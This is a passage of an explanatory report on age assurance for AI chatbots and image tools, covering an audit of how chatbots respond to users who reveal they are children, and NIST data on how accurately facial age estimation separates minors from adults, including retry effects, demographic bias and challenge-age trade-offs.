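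The companies also differed in what they allowed. In September 2025, Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI prohibited sexual content for all users, although its safeguards had sometimes failed. Grok already had what people called a "porn companion", and xAI was reportedly about to let users make six-second videos that could include nudity. The article also cited a Reuters investigation that found Meta's internal rules had permitted its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. Under the British test, a tool that offers nudity to adults needs a highly effective age check. OpenAI's policy at the time would require no check as long as its tools consistently refused sexual requests.

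X restricts Grok's image generation to paying users, which is a weak substitute for an age check because a teenager can pay with a prepaid card or a parent's card. The model-sharing site Civitai bans models of real people, whatever the user's age.

Nudification websites are the furthest from the standard. Only two of the 163 open to British users in April 2026 verified age, although pornography services had been required to use highly effective checks for more than a year. That count predates the British ban on the tools.

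### Do chatbots act when they recognise a child?

Users often reveal that they are minors, so a service can learn this without running a check. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* tested what the five assistants do after a user reveals this, using 1,050 automated conversations between December 2025 and January 2026. A script typed and clicked as a person would, without logging in, and used a new private browser window for each conversation. It posed as a child of 5, 7, 9 or 11 in 720 of the conversations and as a teenager or an adult in the others.

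Some messages stated the child's age, birthday or school year. Others only hinted at it, for example with a sum from the second-grade curriculum or a request for shows similar to *Phineas and Ferb*. The researchers matched the spelling to the child's age, so the five-year-old wrote "i am in kindrgartin". After each message, the script asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. It ended by asking for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot was still answering.

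Most conversations contained one such message. In the longer ones, the script sent six hints and then five direct statements. The table shows how often the chatbots correctly guessed an age under 13.

| Simulated age | After one direct statement | After one hint | After six hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 92% | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 95% | 6% | 47% |
| 11 | 96% | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the last column are rough because they are based on only 15 conversations for each age, but the decline with age is still clear. Chatbots fairly often recognised a five-year-old who misspelled words, but almost never recognised an 11-year-old from hints alone.

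No chatbot blocked the user in any of the 720 conversations, even when it had just said that the user was a child. In two conversations, the chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around but didn't mention a parent's consent to using the service.

The authors call this "willful ignorance". American privacy law requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13, but for general services the duty depends on "actual knowledge" of the child's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. As evidence, the authors cite that chatbots guessed an age more often when hints suggested a teenager or adult (61–73% of the time) than when they suggested a child (46–52%). Meta AI often wrote in a childish style to simulated five-year-olds while estimating that they were over 20.

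Those patterns could have more innocent explanations. A parent might ask about second-grade arithmetic, and a company might train its chatbot to be cautious about calling somebody a child. The chatbots' failure to act on direct statements is harder to excuse. The researchers built their own version with Google's Gemini 3 model and instructed it to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It did so in 59 of 60 short conversations in which the child stated an age or school year. The original chatbots therefore lacked an instruction or a connected system for acting on the ages they detected, and adding one appears to be technically easy.

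The audit is indirect evidence about image generators because it covered text conversations with simulated children under 13. It did not test how the chatbots respond to a 16-year-old who asks for a sexual picture, and the companies may treat logged-in users differently. A dedicated image tool would usually have less information about a user's age than these chatbots did, since it may receive only a photograph and a few words of instruction, and few users would have reason to mention their age.

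## How accurately does facial age estimation tell 17-year-olds from adults?

Facial age estimation is poor at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, but good software seldom mistakes a 17-year-old for someone 25 or older. In an American government test in August 2025, the best algorithms estimated that about 2% of 17-year-olds were 25 or older, while the worst made that error for 52%. A service that requires further proof from anyone estimated to be under 25 can therefore keep out most minors who take the check honestly, but it will also send most adults under 21 to a second check. The test used official photographs, not selfies from users of pornography sites or image generators, so error rates on those services could differ.

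### How an estimator works

Developers train an estimator on a large collection of face photographs labeled with each person's age. The software, usually a neural network, guesses an age for each photograph, and training adjusts it until the guesses come closer to the true ages. It can then estimate the age of a face that was not in the collection.

Age estimation needs only one picture, which the service can delete afterwards, whereas face recognition compares a new picture with a stored one to check whether they show the same person (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*).

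The software estimates a user's age from a selfie, for example as 22.4, and the service compares that estimate with its threshold. Some developers also offer software that only answers yes or no to whether someone is above a threshold. In the American test, this worked no better than estimating an age and comparing it with the threshold.

Lighting, focus, make-up, a beard and sun-damaged skin can all change a facial age estimate, and some people look older than they are. More training data can reduce these errors, but the software will probably still estimate 23 for a 17-year-old who looks 23 to everybody.

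### The American test

The best public evidence comes from an ongoing evaluation by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers anywhere can submit an algorithm for free, at most once every four months, and NIST tests every algorithm on the same photographs.

The August 2025 edition of the report by Hanaoka and colleagues has results for 33 algorithms. NIST used about eleven million photographs from four government collections: visa photographs taken in Mexico, mugshots, photographs from American immigration offices, and webcam pictures from border crossings. The most detailed results are for the immigration-office photographs, which have a plain, usually white background and show people without glasses (NIST, 2026). It would often be harder to estimate age from a selfie taken in a dark room.

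NIST did not test live sessions, in which a user can move closer to the camera or retake the picture. It also did not test disguises or attempts to deceive the software. The algorithms are prototypes, so a vendor's product may perform differently. NIST does not certify the algorithms or set a minimum accuracy.

The software has improved quickly. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that an algorithm from the company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 in May 2026, at 1.7%. Two earlier Dermalog algorithms had let through 13% and 15%. The lowest rate in the first edition, two years earlier, was 4.7%, as Biometric Update reported at the time. Both lowest rates appear to be for 17-year-olds, because the 2024 figures match NIST's later results for that age. Most of the progress came before August 2025,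 when the lowest rate was already 1.9%. The 2026 figure has a margin of one percentage point either way, so the latest gain could be due to chance.

### Why the average error is a poor guide

Suppose an algorithm has a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, which is typical of the better ones. Suppose also that its errors follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on the true age, so that it guesses too high as often as too low. The standard deviation of that curve, which measures its width, is then

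2.5 × √(π ÷ 2) = 3.1 years

17-year-olds are 17½ on average. If the pass mark is 18, the software lets a 17½-year-old in when its estimate is at least half a year too high, which happens 44% of the time. If the pass mark is 25, the estimate has to be at least seven and a half years too high, or 2.4 standard deviations, which happens only 0.8% of the time. The same algorithm, with the same average error, therefore has a false positive rate more than fifty times higher at the lower mark.

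Real algorithms do worse at a mark of 25 than this calculation suggests. The table applies the calculation to the average error of six algorithms in the August 2025 edition and compares the result with the rate Hanaoka and colleagues measured.

| Developer (version) | Mean absolute error, ages 18–24 | 17-year-olds put at 25 or over: bell curve | 17-year-olds put at 25 or over: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
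| Idemia (002) | 2.6 years | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Regula (000) | 2.2 years | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Cognitec (000) | 2.5 years | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Innovatrics (001) | 2.3 years | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Yoti (003) | 3.3 years | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (001) | 5.9 years | 16% | 52% |

Innovatrics had a lower average error than Idemia but let in two and a half times as many 17-year-olds. Yoti, a British company whose face scans are widely used, let in more than three times as many as Idemia.

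Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because some software generally overestimates age, which the bell-curve calculation doesn't account for. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm, for example, put more than half of 17-year-olds at 25 or over, so its typical estimate for them was at least seven years too high.

Very large errors are also more common than a bell curve predicts. With a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, the sizes of individual errors should have a standard deviation of 1.9 years, but for Cognitec's algorithm it was 2.2. This makes little difference to a typical user but matters a lot at an age threshold of 25, because a 17-year-old can pass only if the software makes a very large error.

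The two measures also cover different people. The average error is for ages 18 to 24 and counts every photograph equally. The false positive rate is the average of the rates for twelve groups, defined by sex and region of birth. Each group counts equally, so one group with a high rate can raise the average considerably.

Average error also depends heavily on the photographs. One algorithm was off by an average of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs of people in the same age range, so a vendor could quote an accurate but flattering figure. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of algorithms also changes with the pass mark and the weight given to each age. A service should therefore ask a vendor what share of 17-year-olds pass at the service's planned pass mark, on pictures like those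 its users will take.

### From 14 to 20

The younger a minor is, the more the software has to overestimate their age to let them in. For three of the algorithms, the next table shows the share of people at each age estimated to be 25 or over.

| True age | Idemia (002) | Yoti (003) | Hangzhuo AIlu (001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 25% |
| 15 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44% |
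| 17 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 52% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 8.7% | 59% |
| 19 | 5.7% | 15.9% | 66% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 72% |

The boy in the Radnor case was in ninth grade, when most American pupils are 14 or 15. If he had scanned his face without trying to fool the software, either of the first two algorithms would very probably have stopped him at a challenge age of 25. The software can distinguish pupils his age from adults more easily than it can 17-year-olds, who are the focus of most of the debate.

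This also means that a single false positive rate for "minors" depends on which minors a tester recruits. Yoti's algorithm would have a false positive rate of 1.0% if tested only on 14-year-olds and 6.7% if tested only on 17-year-olds. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that a sample with the wrong mix of ages gives unrepresentative results, and recommend that testers match the ages of the people who will use the system.

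The software is little use for telling 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds. Idemia's algorithm accepted 1.9% of 17-year-olds and 3.0% of 18-year-olds, refusing nearly everyone of either age. In practice, a face scan with a challenge age of 25 lets people in their late twenties and older skip showing a document.

### What a higher mark costs adults

NIST sums up this trade-off in two measures, both of which are weighted averages. *Ineffectiveness* combines the false positive rates for ages 13 to 17. Each age has a population weight, for how many people of that age there are, and a risk weight, for how likely they are to try to get in:

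ineffectiveness = sum over ages of (population weight × risk weight × false positive rate)

In one measure, NIST gives younger children less weight because it assumes they try to use the service less often. The other, *Inconvenience*, combines the false negative rates for ages 18 to 71 with equal weight for each age, as if a 70-year-old were as likely to use the service as a 20-year-old. Both measures give equal weight to the two sexes and to the six regions of birth.

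| Challenge age | Ineffectiveness: Idemia (002) | Ineffectiveness: Yoti (003) | Inconvenience: Idemia (002) | Inconvenience: Yoti (003) | Inconvenience: perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.5% | 4.8% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 19.4% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.1% | 21.6% | 24.1% |

The last column is calculated from NIST's weights, not reported by NIST. Software that estimated every age exactly would still send everyone aged 18 to 24 to a further check if the mark were 25. Those are 7 of the 54 ages from 18 to 71, or 13%. Idemia's figure is only one percentage point higher, so nearly all the inconvenience comes from the mark, and better software would hardly reduce it unless it also allowed the service to lower the mark. Yoti's figures are lower than those of perfect software because its algorithm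 mistakenly puts more young adults over the mark, as it does with more minors.

The ineffectiveness figures are harder to interpret. Yoti's false positive rates for ages 14 to 17 average 3.3% at a mark of 25. Even if no 13-year-old passed, the average over all five ages would be 2.7%, and giving the younger ages less weight should raise it. NIST reports 1.6%, so its weights probably do not add up to one. Analysts can use the measure to compare algorithms and marks, but it is not the share of minors who get in. Hanaoka and colleagues present it as an example of what an analyst might consider.

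The weights would also need to change for an image tool. NIST's weights may suit shops that sell alcohol, but nobody knows whether a 14-year-old is less likely than a 17-year-old to try a nudification app. A service with a young audience would also inconvenience a far larger share of its adult users than the table shows. If 40% of its adult users were under 25, a challenge age of 25 would send well over a third of all its adult users to a second check.

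Raising the estimated age required to pass from 25 to 28 reduces the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 1.9% to 0.7% with Idemia's algorithm, and from 6.7% to 1.9% with Yoti's. It also sends roughly another 5% or 6% of adults to a further check, based on NIST's weights. The extra checks are easier to justify on a nudification service, where wrongly passing one minor can harm several people, than on a pornography site.

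Ofcom's guidance recommends a challenge age but lets each service choose the number. According to Biometric Update, Yoti complained when the guidance appeared and wanted consistent standards. The complaint has some merit, because a service loses fewer customers with a lower challenge age and so has a reason to choose one.

Biometric Update reports that some services have set no challenge age and that Ofcom expects dating services in particular to introduce one. Ofcom's July 2026 review did not cover image generators separately. In the example above, a service without a challenge age would accept 44% of 17-year-olds. A competitor using the same vendor could accept 1%, and both could truthfully advertise an average error of 2.5 years.

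### Trying again

All these rates are for a single photograph, but a refused minor may take another. If each attempt were independent of the last, the chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of passing on one attempt. A false positive rate of 2% would grow to 10% after five attempts and 18% after ten. A rate of 7% would grow to 30% and then 52%, so about half of all 17-year-olds would get in if they were persistent enough.

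One person's attempts are not independent, however, because every picture shows the same face. If software always overestimated one 17-year-old in 50 by eight years and always estimated the others correctly, that one would pass on the first attempt and the others would fail however many times they tried. The overall rate would still be 2%.

NIST's results suggest that the truth lies between these extremes. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. Although he held the camera in much the same way each time, the estimates typically changed by one to three years from one day to the next. They were also almost always too high, often by about five years, and this error persisted for years. One adult is a small sample, but his pictures clearly show both random noise and a lasting error specific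 to the person, which taking a new picture doesn't change.

Estimates for the same person also changed within a minute. When one of the researchers filmed himself with a phone, his estimated age varied from frame to frame even while he sat almost still. It varied more when he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

The earlier example, with a standard deviation of 3.1 years and a challenge age of 25, can show the effect of mixing the two errors. Suppose the lasting error has a standard deviation of 2.5 years and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.9 years, which together give 3.1. This split is an assumption, chosen to roughly match the noise in Kalina's pictures.

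| Errors for someone aged 17½ | Passes on 1st attempt | Passes within 5 attempts | Passes within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent each time | 0.8% | 4% | 8% |
| Partly lasting, partly noise | 0.8% | 3% | 5% |
| The same every time | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

In the middle case, ten attempts make a false positive about six times as likely. The increase would be larger if the attempts were independent, but it is still enough to undo much of the benefit of choosing a good algorithm. The minors who succeed would mostly be those who look old for their age. The calculation assumes that minors take the same kind of picture each time, so one who learns that glasses or a frown help could succeed more often.

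A service can reduce the problem by sending a refused user straight to another method instead of offering a second selfie, but this inconveniences adults whose first picture was blurred. It can also average the estimates from several pictures taken at different moments, which reduces noise but not the lasting error. If averaging removed all the noise in this example, the false positive rate would fall from 0.8% to about 0.1%. Averaging frames from one short video would help less because they share lighting and a camera.

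A limit on attempts works only if the service can recognise someone who has tried before. General assistants with accounts can recognise repeat users fairly easily. Many nudification sites let visitors start without an account, so a minor could reset the count by opening a new browser window. Someone refused by one site could also try another that uses a different vendor, whose algorithm may make different errors about the same face.

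### The Australian trial

Australia tested age checks on live users, which NIST does not do. Its government commissioned the Age Assurance Technology Trial before the country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products, ran the trial and concluded in 2025 that age checks can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively" in Australia.

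The trial's early results, reported by the Australian broadcaster ABC in June 2025, were less reassuring. Face scans guessed school students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases, but the software repeatedly placed some 15-year-olds in their twenties or thirties. If errors followed a bell curve, that 85% figure would imply a standard deviation of about one year, and the software would put a 15-year-old at 20 or over only about once in 100,000 attempts. The results therefore suggest, as NIST's data do, that most errors are small but large ones are much more common than the average error would imply.

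The trial's conclusion is also too general to show how well a face scan works at a particular age limit. A method can be effective as one of several steps and still accept many 15-year-olds when a service uses it alone with no challenge age. The overall conclusion deserves less weight than the error rates because the company that ran the trial makes its money by certifying such products.

### A limit of 16

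The British government asked Ofcom which checks would work for its planned minimum age of 16 on some social media services. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16*, published on 29 October 2026, backs four methods. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* lists them as facial age estimation, banking checks, digital identity and photo identity documents. Credit cards, mobile-network checks and email-based estimation are on Ofcom's list for 18 but not on this one. Credit cards are presumably left out because a 16-year-old can't hold one in Britain.

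Errors may be smaller at 16 than at 18, because NIST found that software was more accurate for children than for adults on the Mexican visa photographs. The best algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. But teenagers' ages are much harder to estimate than babies'. In NIST's first edition in 2024, the average error for ages 13 to 16 ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years.

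With an error of 2.5 years and a pass mark of 16, someone aged 15½ would pass 44% of the time, the same rate as a 17½-year-old when the pass mark is 18. A challenge age of 21 would reduce the 15½-year-old's pass rate to 4%, but it would also turn away 92% of people aged 16½ and 87% of those aged 17½, even though the law would allow them in.

A challenge age therefore causes more trouble at 16 than at 18, because the people it sends to a second check are less likely to have a photo identity document. VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026) reports that about 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence, and that all four of Ofcom's methods use photo identity documents, either as the check itself or as the fallback. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) points out that many adults will have to take a check too. Most of those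 over about 25 should pass with a face scan alone, but a 16-year-old who wants an account will probably need a document.

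## For which groups does facial age estimation fail most often?

Facial age estimation wrongly accepts girls more often than boys, and most of the better algorithms make the most mistakes with girls born in Africa. In NIST's August 2025 results, Regula's algorithm, one of the most accurate, estimated that 7% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa were 25 or over, compared with none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. Other algorithms make the most mistakes with quite different groups, so a service has to check the results for the one it uses. All these figures come from official photographs, not from pornography sites or image tools.

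### Sex and region of birth

The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds that three algorithms estimated to be 25 or older, with the margins of error that Hanaoka and colleagues report.

| Born in | Regula (000): girls | Regula (000): boys | Yoti (003): girls | Yoti (003): boys | Neurotechnology (000): girls | Neurotechnology (000): boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 9 ± 3 | 3 ± 2 | 14 ± 4 | 4 ± 2 | 64 ± 5 | 84 ± 4 |
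| East Africa | 7 ± 2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 11 ± 3 | 1.2 ± 0.9 | 39 ± 5 | 76 ± 4 |
| South Asia | 3 ± 1 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 12 ± 2 | 1.6 ± 0.7 | 13 ± 2 | 20 ± 2 |
| South-East Asia | 2 ± 1 | 1.1 ± 0.8 | 14 ± 3 | 3 ± 2 | 21 ± 4 | 28 ± 4 |
| East Asia | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 12 ± 2 | 2.0 ± 0.6 | 24 ± 2 | 36 ± 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 ± 1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5 ± 2 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 12 ± 3 | 6 ± 2 |

Regula's and Yoti's algorithms accepted more girls than boys from every region. When NIST combined ages 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 algorithms accepted a larger share of girls than boys. Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm is one of the three exceptions, and it accepted more than three-quarters of the boys born in Africa. An algorithm that Dermalog submitted in January 2025 breaks the regional pattern, accepting 31% of girls from Eastern Europe but only 11% of girls from East Africa.

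The margins are 95% intervals, which NIST calculated by drawing 1,000 random samples from its photographs of each group and recording how much the rate varied. They are wide because the groups are small, ranging from 316 photographs of West African boys to 1,563 of East Asian boys. Regula's true rate for East African girls could be between about 5% and 9%, still clearly higher than its rate for East African boys. But nobody can tell from these data whether Yoti's algorithm is worse for girls from South-East Asia or from East Africa.

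The zero for East European boys is less precise than it looks. The method gives a margin of zero whenever the software made no mistakes on a group, because every sample drawn from that group will also contain none. By a common rule of thumb, when no errors occur in *n* cases, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. The group has at least 316 photographs, so that limit is almost 1%.

Incorrect birth dates could explain some of the regional differences. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) points out that software trained on declared birth dates learns to match the records, whether or not they are right. Incorrect records also affect testing. If an immigration file lists a 20-year-old as 17, an estimate of 25 will count as a false positive. Incorrect records may be more common for people from countries where many births go unregistered.

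Incorrect birth dates can't explain most of the gap, because every algorithm was tested on the same photographs with the same recorded dates. Neurotechnology's next version, from July 2024, accepted 10% of West African boys, down from 84%. A more likely explanation, from Hanaoka and colleagues, is that developers train their software on different collections of faces, and the software tends to do worse on groups with few pictures in its collection.

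More training pictures may not fully remove the differences in accuracy between groups. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) reports that an estimator made its smallest errors on people aged 15 to 24, even though some older age bands had about as many training pictures. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in how people's appearance varies. The result covers age bands, not sex or ethnicity, but some other groups of faces could be harder to judge for the same reason.

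### Why NIST does not use skin tone

NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. It considered the Fitzpatrick scale, which AI researchers often use to sort faces by skin tone, but rejected it for three reasons. Dermatologists designed the scale to describe how easily skin burns in the sun, and it doesn't measure pigmentation accurately. Software also can't reliably recover skin tone from a photograph, because the result depends on the lighting and camera settings. NIST's main objection is that skin tone is only one of many features an estimator may rely on, along with cheekbones, jaws, eyebrows and eyelids.

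Region of birth is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity. NIST groups Nigeria, which itself has several large ethnic groups, with seven other countries. It also leaves out countries with a long history of immigration from other continents, such as Britain, France and the United States, because birthplace doesn't reliably indicate ethnicity there. The 34 countries it uses include none in Latin America, the Caribbean or Western Europe.

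These comparisons therefore leave out most of the people whom British and American age checks affect. A Black girl born in London may or may not resemble the West African group in the features that matter to the software, and her clothes, hairstyle and camera will probably be different. The results are good evidence that an algorithm can perform very unequally across groups, but they do not give the error rate for any ethnic group in Britain.

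### What averages and the Gini figure hide

Regula's false positive rate for 17-year-olds averages 2.4% across NIST's twelve groups, about a quarter of its rate for West African girls. A service that compares algorithms only by their averages can choose the wrong one for its users. Innovatrics' 2025 algorithm had a lower average than Yoti's (4.8% against 6.7%) and was far better for East Asian girls (1.4% against 12%), but it was probably worse for West African girls (22% against 14%).

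To show how unequal the rates are, NIST borrows the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

Gini = average gap between two groups ÷ (2 × average rate)

A Gini of zero means all groups have the same rate. Any two groups' rates for Regula differ by 2.9 percentage points on average, and the average rate is 2.4%, so its Gini is about 0.6. NIST (2026) says in its report cards that lower values mean more equitable outcomes.

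That is true only in a relative sense. Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm had the lowest Gini of all 33 for 17-year-olds, at 0.13, because its error rates were high for every group. It accepted 52% of 17-year-olds on average, and the typical gap between two groups was 14 percentage points, almost five times Regula's. A girl from West Africa would be much more likely to get past Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm than Regula's.

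Chance also inflates the Gini when errors are rare. Suppose an algorithm had a 0.5% chance of accepting a 17-year-old from any group, and each group had 400 photographs. Each group would average two mistakes, but some would have none and others four or five. This variation alone would produce a Gini of nearly 0.4. The Gini also doesn't show which groups have the highest error rates, so it is most useful next to the full table of rates.

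Average error in years is even less informative about fairness. Regula's average error for adults aged 18 to 30 was similar for women (2.6 years) and men (2.3 years), but at a challenge age of 25 the same algorithm let through girls aged 14 to 17 at four times the rate of boys the same age. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* therefore recommends comparing how often each group faces a wrong refusal or a manual review, since those are what people experience.

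### Poor photographs, glasses and make-up

Photo quality can affect the accuracy of age estimates more than a person's sex does. NIST's border photographs come from webcams, and often the head is turned or the face is dark against a bright background. The table compares the share of 14- to 17-year-olds estimated to be 25 or over in these photographs with the share in the immigration-office photographs used for the earlier figures.

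| Algorithm | Boys: office photo | Boys: border photo | Girls: office photo | Girls: border photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Regula (000) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Yoti (003) | 0.8% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| Youverse (000) | 2.6% | 24.8% | 5.1% | 14.3% |

For boys, 28 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate on the lower-quality border photographs than on the office photographs. Yoti's algorithm accepted a larger share of boys in border photographs than of girls in office photographs. With Youverse's algorithm, the gap between the sexes reversed on the border photographs. The two sets may contain different mixes of ages, so picture quality may not account for the whole difference. NIST has not worked out how much of it comes from blur, lighting or head angle. Since January 2026, however, it has also reported average error by the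 number of pixels between the pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

The software rarely rejects a poor photograph. Every algorithm except Jumio's produced an estimate for more than 99% of the border photographs. To avoid these errors, a service needs a separate quality check that prompts the user to find better light or face the camera. This would take most adults a few seconds.

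Eyeglasses also increased errors for both men and women in four of the six algorithms in NIST's first edition. Robin Tombs, the chief executive of Yoti, says that many models guess higher ages for people wearing glasses and that some guess much higher for a smile or a frown, Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance* reports. He sells a competing product, but he admits that Yoti's earlier models had trouble with expressions. He has asked NIST to repeat its glasses and expressions test with teenagers and young adults. The test would be worth repeating because nobody in the office photographs wears glasses, so the published rates may be too low for minors who do.

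NIST did not test the effect of make-up. Make-up could be one reason girls pass more often, since many people use it to look older, but it could also make adults look younger by hiding lines and blemishes. Comparing age estimates for the same teenagers with and without make-up would isolate its effect.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) names facial deformities, alongside gender and skin colour, as a possible source of bias. NIST's records include sex, age and country of birth but not disability, so its tables give no error rate for people with facial differences or conditions that affect growth. Age estimation could fail these people more often than its average error suggests. If a condition makes a woman of 35 look 20, the software will probably underestimate her age every time, even if she takes another selfie. A boy who went through puberty very early could pass as an adult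 at 14.

### Which adults the software turns away

Facial age estimation tends to pass more minors and refuse fewer adults in groups whose ages it overestimates. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm accepted about 14% of 18-year-old women from West Africa but only 0.2% of 18-year-old men from Eastern Europe. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that Entrust's Onfido algorithm had false negative rates of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men.

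The pattern can change with age. Among 17-year-olds, Cognitec's algorithm overestimated the ages of West African girls the most. In the mid-twenties, its estimates were lowest relative to true age for East European women, so they are the most likely to have to prove their age again after turning 25.

Among adults, however, age affects the failure rate much more than sex or origin does. Regula's algorithm referred 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds to another age check, so they need another proof of age to get in. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* considers age estimation more inclusive than age verification, which is true for a 40-year-old without papers but hardly for a 19-year-old without them.

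The chance that a service shuts an adult out completely is

chance of failing the face scan × chance of having no other accepted proof

If 5% of adults at every age had no other proof of age, Regula's algorithm would exclude 4.4% of 20-year-olds but almost no 40-year-olds, because nearly all 40-year-olds pass the scan. The 5% is only an example, and the true share is probably higher among young adults. Many British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence, and some will still have neither when they turn 18. Recent migrants may hold foreign documents that a service doesn't accept.

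*Facial Age Estimation* (2025) lists wrongful exclusion and discrimination caused by biased training data among the technology's main risks. The harm from exclusion depends on what a wrongly excluded adult loses. An adult who can't pass a check on a pornography site or an adult image generator loses entertainment. If a general assistant checks age at login, they could lose a tool they need for work or study, unless people who fail the check get the version meant for teenagers.

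A wrong age estimate can have far worse consequences at the border than on an image generator. The British government plans to use facial age estimation there, and children's charities want it to drop the plan. They fear that racial bias in the software will push more child refugees into the adult asylum system, according to The News International's *AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children* (2026). Their concern is reasonable, because NIST found that most of the better algorithms overestimate the ages of African girls more than those of other groups.

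### What this means for image tools

If an age check is meant to keep minors from seeing pornography, the rates for girls and boys matter equally. If it is meant to stop minors from making fake nudes of classmates, the rate for boys matters more, because boys appear to make most of this material.

The next table shows each algorithm's rates averaged over the six regions, then weighted by sex on the assumption that 11 boys try to get in for every 4 girls. That ratio is in line with the shares of boys and girls who told Common Sense Media that they had made AI sexual content. The rates are for 17-year-olds in office-quality photographs.

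| Algorithm | 17-year-old girls accepted | 17-year-old boys accepted | Equal numbers of each | 11 boys to 4 girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (002) | 3.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Regula (000) | 4.1% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Yoti (003) | 11.3% | 2.1% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Neurotechnology (000) | 29% | 42% | 35% | 38% |

For the first three algorithms, the usual average overstates how many likely makers of these images would get through. With Yoti's, the rate falls by about a third. But girls would still make up two-thirds of the minors it wrongly accepted, despite being only about a quarter of those who tried. A service that looked only at who got in could easily conclude that girls were its main problem.

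The ratio of 11 to 4 is only a rough guide, because the survey did not count fake nudes of classmates separately. The lower rate for boys also holds only for good pictures. Yoti's rate for boys rose almost tenfold on the border photographs, so a boy who scans his face in a dark bedroom may have a better chance of passing than these figures suggest. An image tool would probably gain more from refusing poor pictures than from choosing an algorithm with a smaller gap between the sexes.

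### Are the gaps closing?

The gaps between groups are mostly narrowing in percentage points, but by August 2025 they had not narrowed in relative terms. Eleven developers had submitted at least two versions by then. Between their first and latest versions, nine reduced their average false positive rate for 17-year-olds. But the Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality between groups, rose for eight developers, stayed the same for two and fell only for Neurotechnology.

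Yoti's progress is typical. Between its 2023 and 2025 algorithms, the average pass rate fell from 19% to 11% for girls and from 3% to 2% for boys. The gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 9, but girls were still more than five times as likely as boys to pass, and the Gini was 0.46 for both algorithms. Some of the rise in other developers' Ginis may be due to chance, which affects the Gini when errors are rare.

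An update can also increase errors for one group. Dermalog's second algorithm accepted 29% of 17-year-old East Asian girls, up from 14% with its first. A service should therefore test each new version on each group separately before switching, even if the vendor's average has improved.

Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that disparities are falling among the latest algorithms, and that Innovatrics had reduced its average error for East Africans of both sexes to below 3.5 years. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark Shufti makes debut* reports that in February, an algorithm from ROC had the lowest average error of all submissions for people from West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. These are averages, though, and the Regula example shows that they may be a poor guide to who gets past a challenge age.

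### A separate pass mark for each group

In theory, a service could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher challenge age for the groups whose age the software overestimates. Regula's algorithm accepted 0.3% of boys aged 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25, and the same share of girls at 28. At least on these photographs, setting the challenge age three years higher for girls would therefore remove the gap between the sexes. Yoti's algorithm would need a difference of slightly more than three years.

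The service would first have to know each user's sex. It could ask, but a girl could get in by saying she was a boy. It could also estimate sex from the face, but that would add a second source of error and collect more sensitive data for a check that was supposed to need only an age. Ethnicity would be even harder to determine, because people don't fit neatly into six regions of birth and many have parents from two of them.

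The marks would also be unreliable, because with a few hundred photographs per group, some of the adjustment would reflect only chance. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* warns that choosing a margin on the same data used to judge the system makes the system look better than it will be in practice. A developer would need one large set of faces to choose the marks and another to test them.

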